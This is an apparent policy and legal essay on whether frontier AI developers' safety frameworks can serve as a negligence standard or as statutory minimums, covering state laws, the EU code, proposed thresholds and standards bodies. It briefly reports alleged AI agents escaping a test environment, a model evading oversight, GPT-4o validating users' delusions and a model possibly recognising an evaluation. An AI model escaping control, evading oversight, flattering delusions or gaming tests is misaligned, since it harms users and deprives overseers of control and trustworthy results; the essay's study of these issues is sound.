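A plaintiff can win without showing a custom. Only one towing line in *The T. J. Hooper* supplied radios, and the plaintiffs still won. A plaintiff could likewise find the best provision in any company's framework, as SaferAI did to calculate the peer ceiling, and argue that the other companies were too lax. But Hand knew that radios were cheap and that they worked. A court could more easily conclude this about isolating a dangerous test from the internet than about a new method of detecting deception.

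### Using them as a shield

A developer whose framework has every common element could argue that it did what careful companies do. How much this argument should help depends on why custom counts as evidence. Fuchsberg mentions that custom reflects the judgement and experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives others a chance to learn the safe way.

Copying weakens the first of these reasons but not the others. A copied framework still shows that a precaution is practical and that any competitor could have known about it, which is what a plaintiff needs to prove about a precaution the developer left out. A developer defending itself has to show that its precautions were good enough, and for that it needs the independent judgement that copying removes. The shared elements should therefore be stronger evidence against a developer that omits one than for a developer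 that has them all.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on users, and the ten counts include negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). OpenAI responded by pointing to its "industry leading protections and policies", as quoted in the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). Even if OpenAI does lead the industry, the industry as a whole may be lagging.

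The frameworks would help neither side much in many of the current cases, because they deal with catastrophes. In April 2026, Jane Doe sued OpenAI for negligence, among other things. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o validated users' delusions. A threshold for biological weapons would not help a jury decide whether OpenAI should have prevented GPT-4o from doing that. In October, eight more states sued OpenAI on a single day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the states' claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media.

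The Hugging Face attack is much closer to what the frameworks are for. OpenAI could use its point that other labs have identified the same challenge as a defence based on custom. *Behymer* suggests that a court might look at what OpenAI knew as well as what is common. Developers commonly reduce a model's refusals to measure its abilities, just as freight trains commonly jolt. But if OpenAI had signs that its agents were escaping, as California alleges, it knew about a particular danger, and the usual practice may no longer have been careful enough.

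The suit by Irreplaceable Education Fund and other advocacy groups goes further by accusing five developers at once. The plaintiffs allege that the companies know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems". If they can prove this, the companies' shared practice will be no defence, because the plaintiffs are challenging that practice itself.

### When a company's own promise is the standard

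California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. California law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices", according to Xinhua. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim depends on showing that OpenAI was less careful than its competitors, because a company can mislead the public or endanger a community while doing what everyone else in its industry does.

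In the introduction to the state's complaint, the California Attorney General accordingly says little about industry practice and mainly compares OpenAI's conduct with the company's own assurances about monitoring and secure testing. The Attorney General calls those assurances misleading and the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state also argues that people who use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This again raises the problem of strangers, who bear a risk they never agreed to.

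The complaint also shows how hard it can be to find out what a developer does. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to Boone. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to get one company's records, a private plaintiff will find it very hard to prove the custom of a whole industry, though published promises are much easier to find.

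Such a promise can count against a company in a negligence case too. American courts generally let juries consider a company's own safety rules as evidence, though breaking a rule is not automatically negligent. If a company promised in its framework to have outsiders attack a model's filters before release, it evidently knew of the precaution and thought it practical. It would struggle to argue that skipping the test was reasonable, unless something had changed since.

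This gives lawyers a reason to recommend weaker promises. A future plaintiff could read "we will notify the authorities immediately" to a jury, but could make little use of "we may notify." xAI made nearly this change in 2025, though there is no evidence that fear of lawsuits was the reason. Courts can reduce the problem by treating a broken promise as evidence of negligence instead of proof, so that a company does not lose merely because it promised more than the law required. They can also hold a company that promised nothing to the same standard of reasonable care. But a plaintiff suing that company would have to prove that the precaution was known and practical without a promise from the company to cite, and would probably turn to the frameworks of competitors that had promised more.

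## Whether the shared elements can become legal minimums

A court judges a developer's care after an accident, and it can decide that the whole industry was too lax. A legislature that wants a legal minimum has to specify in advance what every covered developer must do. Three US states and the European Union have already built rules around the frameworks. They have mostly adopted the shared headings and left each company to decide how much safety is enough.

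### What the laws require

A law can require a process or a result. For example, a food law could require every restaurant to write and follow a hygiene plan, or to keep its meat below 5°C. An inspector can enforce either rule, but a restaurant that plans to store its meat at 15°C, and does so, breaks only the temperature rule.

The table gives the main duty in each text. The wording comes from the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For the European code, the table uses METR's quotation. The last row, from Counsel Stack, gives an earlier version of New York's law that legislators later replaced.

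| Text | Operative words | Kind of duty | Who chooses the level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026 | A published framework "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics, and the developer must comply with it | Process | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The framework "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the same topics | Process | The developer |
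| Illinois's S.B. 315, from January 2028 | California's wording, plus a yearly "independent audit of compliance" | Process, with an outside check | The developer |
| EU code of practice | Signatories "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" that "are measurable" | Process, with some rules on content | Mostly the developer |
| RAISE Act as first passed | "Implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Result | In the end, a court |

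One of California's ten topics is how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". A company could describe an approach that gives those practices very little weight. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", but it sets no penalty for having a weaker framework than everyone else.

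A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a company loosen a threshold, release a model the next day, and publish the change and its justification weeks later. A court might well hold the company to the version that was public when it released the model.

New York's wording is a little firmer because it calls for a detailed description of how a company handles the problem. "We consult experts when we set thresholds" describes an approach but hardly provides that detail. New York's legislators also used the convergence as a reason to act. In the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, an amending bill, they found that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers disclosed too little.

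Illinois borrowed many of its core duties from California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and added an audit requirement. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted report within 30 days.

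This audit should catch companies that ignore their own rules, but it won't catch bad rules, because the auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with a law that lets the developer choose the level of safety. For instance, an auditor checking xAI's 50% limit on lying would have to pass a model that lied 49% of the time.

The European code specifies more of what a framework must contain. A signatory must define at least one tier of risk that its model has not yet reached, so it has to decide what to do about a danger before the danger arrives. The tiers must also be measurable, though a signatory could still set them too high or too low. xAI's percentages would count as measurable, but Google's threshold for research that has accelerated "substantially" probably would not.

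### What legislators took from the frameworks

Five of METR's nine elements have a clear counterpart among the ten topics in the state laws: capability thresholds, deployment mitigations, model-weight security, accountability and updates. Full elicitation, the frequency of testing and the two kinds of halting condition do not. The topic closest to halting is how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. A company could address that topic without committing to halt under any condition, for example by saying that its chief executive reads the test results and then decides.

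Legislators also added topics that METR's list of nine elements leaves out. Developers must describe how they respond to safety incidents and how they manage the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades their oversight. That risk is much closer to what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026 than anything on METR's list.

New York and Illinois also took a side in the dispute over baselines. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information only if the public can already get it in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". Dangerous instructions therefore still count if the only other public source is a competitor's chatbot, whereas under Amazon's wording they might not.

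CSIS summarises the overall pattern as agreement on how to govern frontier models and disagreement on what to govern. The rules differ widely in scope:

| Question | Recent US state laws | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Which models do the main duties cover? | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, from developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and smaller ones that the European AI Office designates |
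| Which risks? | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control, loss of control | The same, plus large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
| How much harm? | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Serious incidents include a single death, a rights violation or serious environmental harm |

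These differences determine which developers a legal minimum would bind. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more above 10²⁵. By that count, the European rules covered about six times as many models as a 10²⁶ threshold would. The three largest all came from OpenAI or xAI. The list is probably incomplete, because companies often don't publish how much computing power they used. But a strict requirement for "every covered developer" would mean little if outsiders could identify only two such developers from public estimates.

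### What dropped out on the way

American bills lost their most demanding provisions as they moved towards passage. California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators also removed it from the RAISE Act. In both states, a large developer now only has to disclose the extent to which it involved outside evaluators. Illinois kept an outside evaluation requirement in the form of an audit, and a pending bill in Michigan also requires outside evaluation. The European code requires it unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts.

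New York also dropped its only direct limit on releases. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the earlier version prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. A court could have applied that rule even to a company whose own framework allowed the release. California's S.B. 53 omits S.B. 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics had called this requirement technically infeasible.

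CSIS thinks legislators probably dropped such provisions because industry opposed them and because of a concern that they were too prescriptive. It describes the most widely supported measures as the "minimum common denominator" that the parties would accept. This is good evidence that the laws, like the frameworks, tend to include what companies don't mind, but weaker evidence that the dropped provisions would have worked. At least one objection to the shutdown duty had some merit, because a developer can't shut down copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

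### Turning METR's counts into a rule

Suppose a legislature decided to require every element that enough companies already have. METR's counts from December 2025 show what it would get.

| Required if found in at least | Elements required | Missing elements that companies would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| 12 frameworks | Three: deployment mitigations, accountability, update policy | None |
| 11 frameworks | Four: the above and model-weight security | 1, at Naver |
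| 9 frameworks | Seven: the above and capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, evaluation frequency | 10, at five companies |
| 8 frameworks | Eight: the above and conditions for halting development | 14, at six companies |
| 7 frameworks | All nine, with full elicitation | 19, at six companies |

A rule based on unanimity would leave all twelve frameworks unchanged and affect only companies that have none. Those companies could comply by promising some filters, some oversight and an occasional revision. Seven of the twelve companies, including most of the leading ones, would also have nothing to add under the rule of nine, although it looks much stronger.

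None of these rules specifies what an element must contain. Suppose Company D sets one capability threshold, for a model that can design and release a new pathogen without human help. It promises not to deploy such a model without safeguards, and to test each model once before release, put a password on the weights, filter some requests, have a manager and an outside adviser oversee the policy, and reread the policy every year. Company D's framework has all seven elements but would hardly ever require the company to do anything.

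The counts also change over time. If the law automatically followed current practice, the rule of nine would have lost its condition for halting deployment when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. A fixed list would prevent this, but it would also preserve any mistakes in it.

### A minimum set at the peer ceiling

A legislature could ignore the counts and require the best provision found in any framework, which would set the legal minimum at SaferAI's peer ceiling. This is attractive because at least one company has already promised each provision.

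However, nobody has tried all the provisions together, and one that suits G42 may not suit OpenAI. Some of the best provisions are only promises, so they don't show that a company can carry them out.

Under such a rule, a company that volunteered a strict new safeguard would legally bind itself and all its competitors to it. A cautious company might therefore keep its best ideas private. A rich one might instead promise a safeguard that smaller competitors couldn't afford. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by using the peer ceiling once, as a list of candidate requirements to examine on their merits.

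### Common thresholds based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues have the most developed proposal for filling in the content. In July 2026, they proposed minimum thresholds that would apply to every company, with a shared way of measuring whether a model has crossed them. Companies could set stricter thresholds. The proposal's thresholds start from expected harm for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and from the speed of AI progress for automated research.

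The cyber threshold is the closest to ready. Its lowest level applies once a model can complete all 32 steps of the simulated attack on a corporate network. Evaluators would fix the number of attempts beforehand and allow every model the same 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed this level in April 2026, so both OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to respond.

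Under Anterola and colleagues' rule, a model crosses the threshold if the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. The rule is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result, but one still can, because with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever there has been at least one success. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

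This makes the number of attempts very important. A model with a true success rate of 2% has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, and an 87% chance in 100. A regulator could instead require the lower end to be above 5%. Mythos Preview, with a lower end of 26%, would still cross, but GPT-5.5, with 2.5%, would not. Somebody would have to choose between these versions, because the data alone can't show which to use.

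The token budget also matters. Models kept improving as evaluators raised it from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails the test might succeed for an attacker who uses more tokens.

The calculation of expected harm is less ready for use in a law. In the main example, giving the public access to a model about as capable as Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion of cyber damage a year. The state laws treat $1 billion of damage as catastrophic. To stay below that amount, a developer would have to restrict access until the added harm fell below about 1.5% of what public access would cause.

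Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative, and they warn that the state laws count damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. They attribute about 73% of the estimate to common crimes such as phishing, where they believe defenders already make the most use of AI. So 1.5% is reasonable for an auditor to investigate, but it would be a poor number to put in a statute.

For biological weapons, the method produced no usable threshold. Cyberattacks happen constantly and leave records, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no data for checking predictions. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that met all three of their conditions: several groups had validated it, it covered the whole path to an attack, and the best models did not already score near the maximum.

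Anthropic's trials show why a numerical legal limit would be risky. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it, and people who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had chosen a factor of 2 in advance as a warning sign. If that had been the legal limit, Claude Opus 4.5 would have been just inside it, based on small samples and with no published confidence intervals. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful than Claude Opus 4.5, which could be a real difference, chance, or a sign that the model recognised the test.

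The state laws count an incident as catastrophic at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while Anterola and colleagues focused on the far larger attacks that the companies' thresholds are meant to address. A model could therefore stay below their biological threshold and still contribute to harm that is catastrophic under the state laws.

The threshold for automated research applies when AI makes progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. Three months at five times the trend would bring 15 months of ordinary progress, 12 more than usual. At double speed, gaining those 12 extra months would take a year. Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold version because it fits the wording Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already use, and they call it the minimum common denominator. METR estimates that Anthropic was close to its own threshold in October 2026 but far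 from this one.

No authority can enforce any of these thresholds yet. Anterola and colleagues think the European code or a successor to S.B. 53 could make them enforceable.

### The case for codifying now

Supporters of early legislation can point to how easily xAI, Google and Anthropic weakened their voluntary promises. A law that bound every developer would remove competition as a reason to weaken them, at least among the companies it covered.

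CSIS makes a related argument about Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Mythos to the public. The decision was consistent with what companies had promised in Seoul, but no authority could have forced Anthropic to make it, and another company might have released the model. The main benefit of a legal duty would be to protect the public from less careful companies.

A modest law would also add little burden, because the largest developers already do most of what it would require. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws already amount to a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models everywhere. Even a rule that only specified which headings a framework must include would give officials a document to inspect and a company officer to question.

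Legal minimums could, however, freeze early practice, and one early threshold has probably lasted too long already. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and most state bills still do, although developers have since learned to build capable models with less computing power. Governor Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed S.B. 1047 in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

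California has a partial remedy. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires a state department to review the definitions of covered models and developers every year from January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general make rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but legislators removed that power.

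Lawmakers can also copy early choices from one law into another. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as having met one of its main duties if it agreed to follow the EU's safety requirements. This would spare companies from doing the same work twice, but it would also bring any errors in the European code into Illinois law.

The risk of freezing practice in law varies by element. A duty to protect model weights can refer to security standards that other bodies keep up to date, whereas a duty to use a particular biological test could be obsolete within a year, because models may have mastered it by then. Someone who favours codifying now could therefore start with weight security, which nearly all the texts in CSIS's comparison already include. Anthropic's proposal to legislators left it out, which CSIS finds surprising.

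### The case for disclosure and verification first

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026, defends California's more gradual approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. S.B. 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that legislators can base the next law on. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly argues that starting with transparency builds evidence without freezing the technology.

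This position fits the state of the evidence well. Nobody knows where a biological threshold should be, and a law that required one level would stop companies from trying others. If each of five companies has to publish its threshold, test results and incidents, outsiders can compare their approaches.

Disclosure works only if it is informative, and companies have some control over that. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. A framework can also be too general to be useful, which is why the Carnegie report treats the required level of detail as one of California's most important choices. Disclosure also has no natural end point, so a company or a reluctant legislator can always say that the evidence isn't good enough yet.

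The people giving this advice come from the same small field as everyone else involved. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives developers' assessments of their internal risks. These connections are a reason to want verifiers with no ties to the companies, though they don't make the argument wrong.

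### The case for a public body that sets the level

A regulator could require more than companies usually do, just as an aviation authority can require equipment that no airline has chosen to install. It could see confidential results from every company and tighten a threshold without waiting for a new law. It could also consider the harm an attack would do to people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

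Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to start a formal standard-setting process and hold companies to the resulting standards. Agencies could begin with minimum safety measures drawn from the companies' own commitments. The elements the frameworks share would then serve as a starting list, and the agency would decide which were good enough.

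Companies disagree about how much power such a body should have. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the public proposals of five developers:

| Company | Who would oversee frontier models | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency | Could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| Microsoft, in a 2023 proposal | A new regulator | Would license models before deployment |
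| Google | A new body, funded by the industry and supervised by the government | Developers would certify their own models before releasing much more capable ones |
| OpenAI | An existing federal centre for testing AI | Does not say whether it could halt a release |
| Meta | The government would receive partly trained models and technical staff during training | None, since Meta rejects review before release |

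Here too, the agreement is limited to headings. All five accept some role for government, but they disagree about whether anyone outside the company could stop a release. Two of them would give a regulator more power than the other three would, which shows that companies do not always ask for the least demanding rule.

Proposals in Congress have moved towards a stronger regulator. According to CSIS, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, followed the same core elements as the state laws and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. By early December, members had proposed three major bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of the proposals is law, and they differ in how much safety they would require. One would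 require approval before the release of an advanced model, while another sets no binding federal safety standards.

A regulator would still face the evidence gaps that troubled Anterola and colleagues. It could choose a level without knowing whether it was right, and its choice would carry more authority than a company's guess. It would also need experts, many of whom work for the companies. But a regulator can at least order the missing tests, and it has less reason than a developer to hope they turn out well.

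### The case for leaving standards to the industry

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

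*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the three companies' plan for a body with that tentative name. It would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

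There is a reasonable case for such a body. The three companies have more experience of testing frontier models than any government, and they could revise a standard in weeks. They could also settle details that the frameworks leave open, such as how many attempts a cyber test should allow. If they agreed on a precise threshold and published their reasons, that would be more useful than twelve separate headings.

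The companies have modelled their plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine its members and expel them. Federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join, and the SEC supervises FINRA's work. The planned authority would have no such supervisor, and the companies have not set out what enforcement powers it would have. A member that disliked a standard might leave. Bill Gates was among those who said that month that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

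Competitors have a different objection, which is that large firms would write rules for their rivals. Pielemeier and colleagues cite a Cohere post asking who gets to define the rules for AI as an example of pushback against the leading companies' proposals. If the authority required an audit that cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue and 5% at one with $100 million. The leading companies could sincerely believe that the audit was necessary and still benefit from it.

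Cohere has its own interest here, because a rule based on METR's counts would require it to add more to its framework than almost any other developer. Some of its models may also pose too little danger to justify the cost of complying. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would protect the smallest developers, but it would also exempt a small company that built a very dangerous model. Giving smaller developers and outside experts a real share of the votes would address the objection more directly.

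A private standard could also gain legal force without a legislative vote. Developers in California and New York must describe how they incorporate the industry's consensus practices, and auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If the new authority writes the testing standards and certifies the auditors, a court or official interpreting those phrases may well turn to documents that three of the regulated companies wrote.
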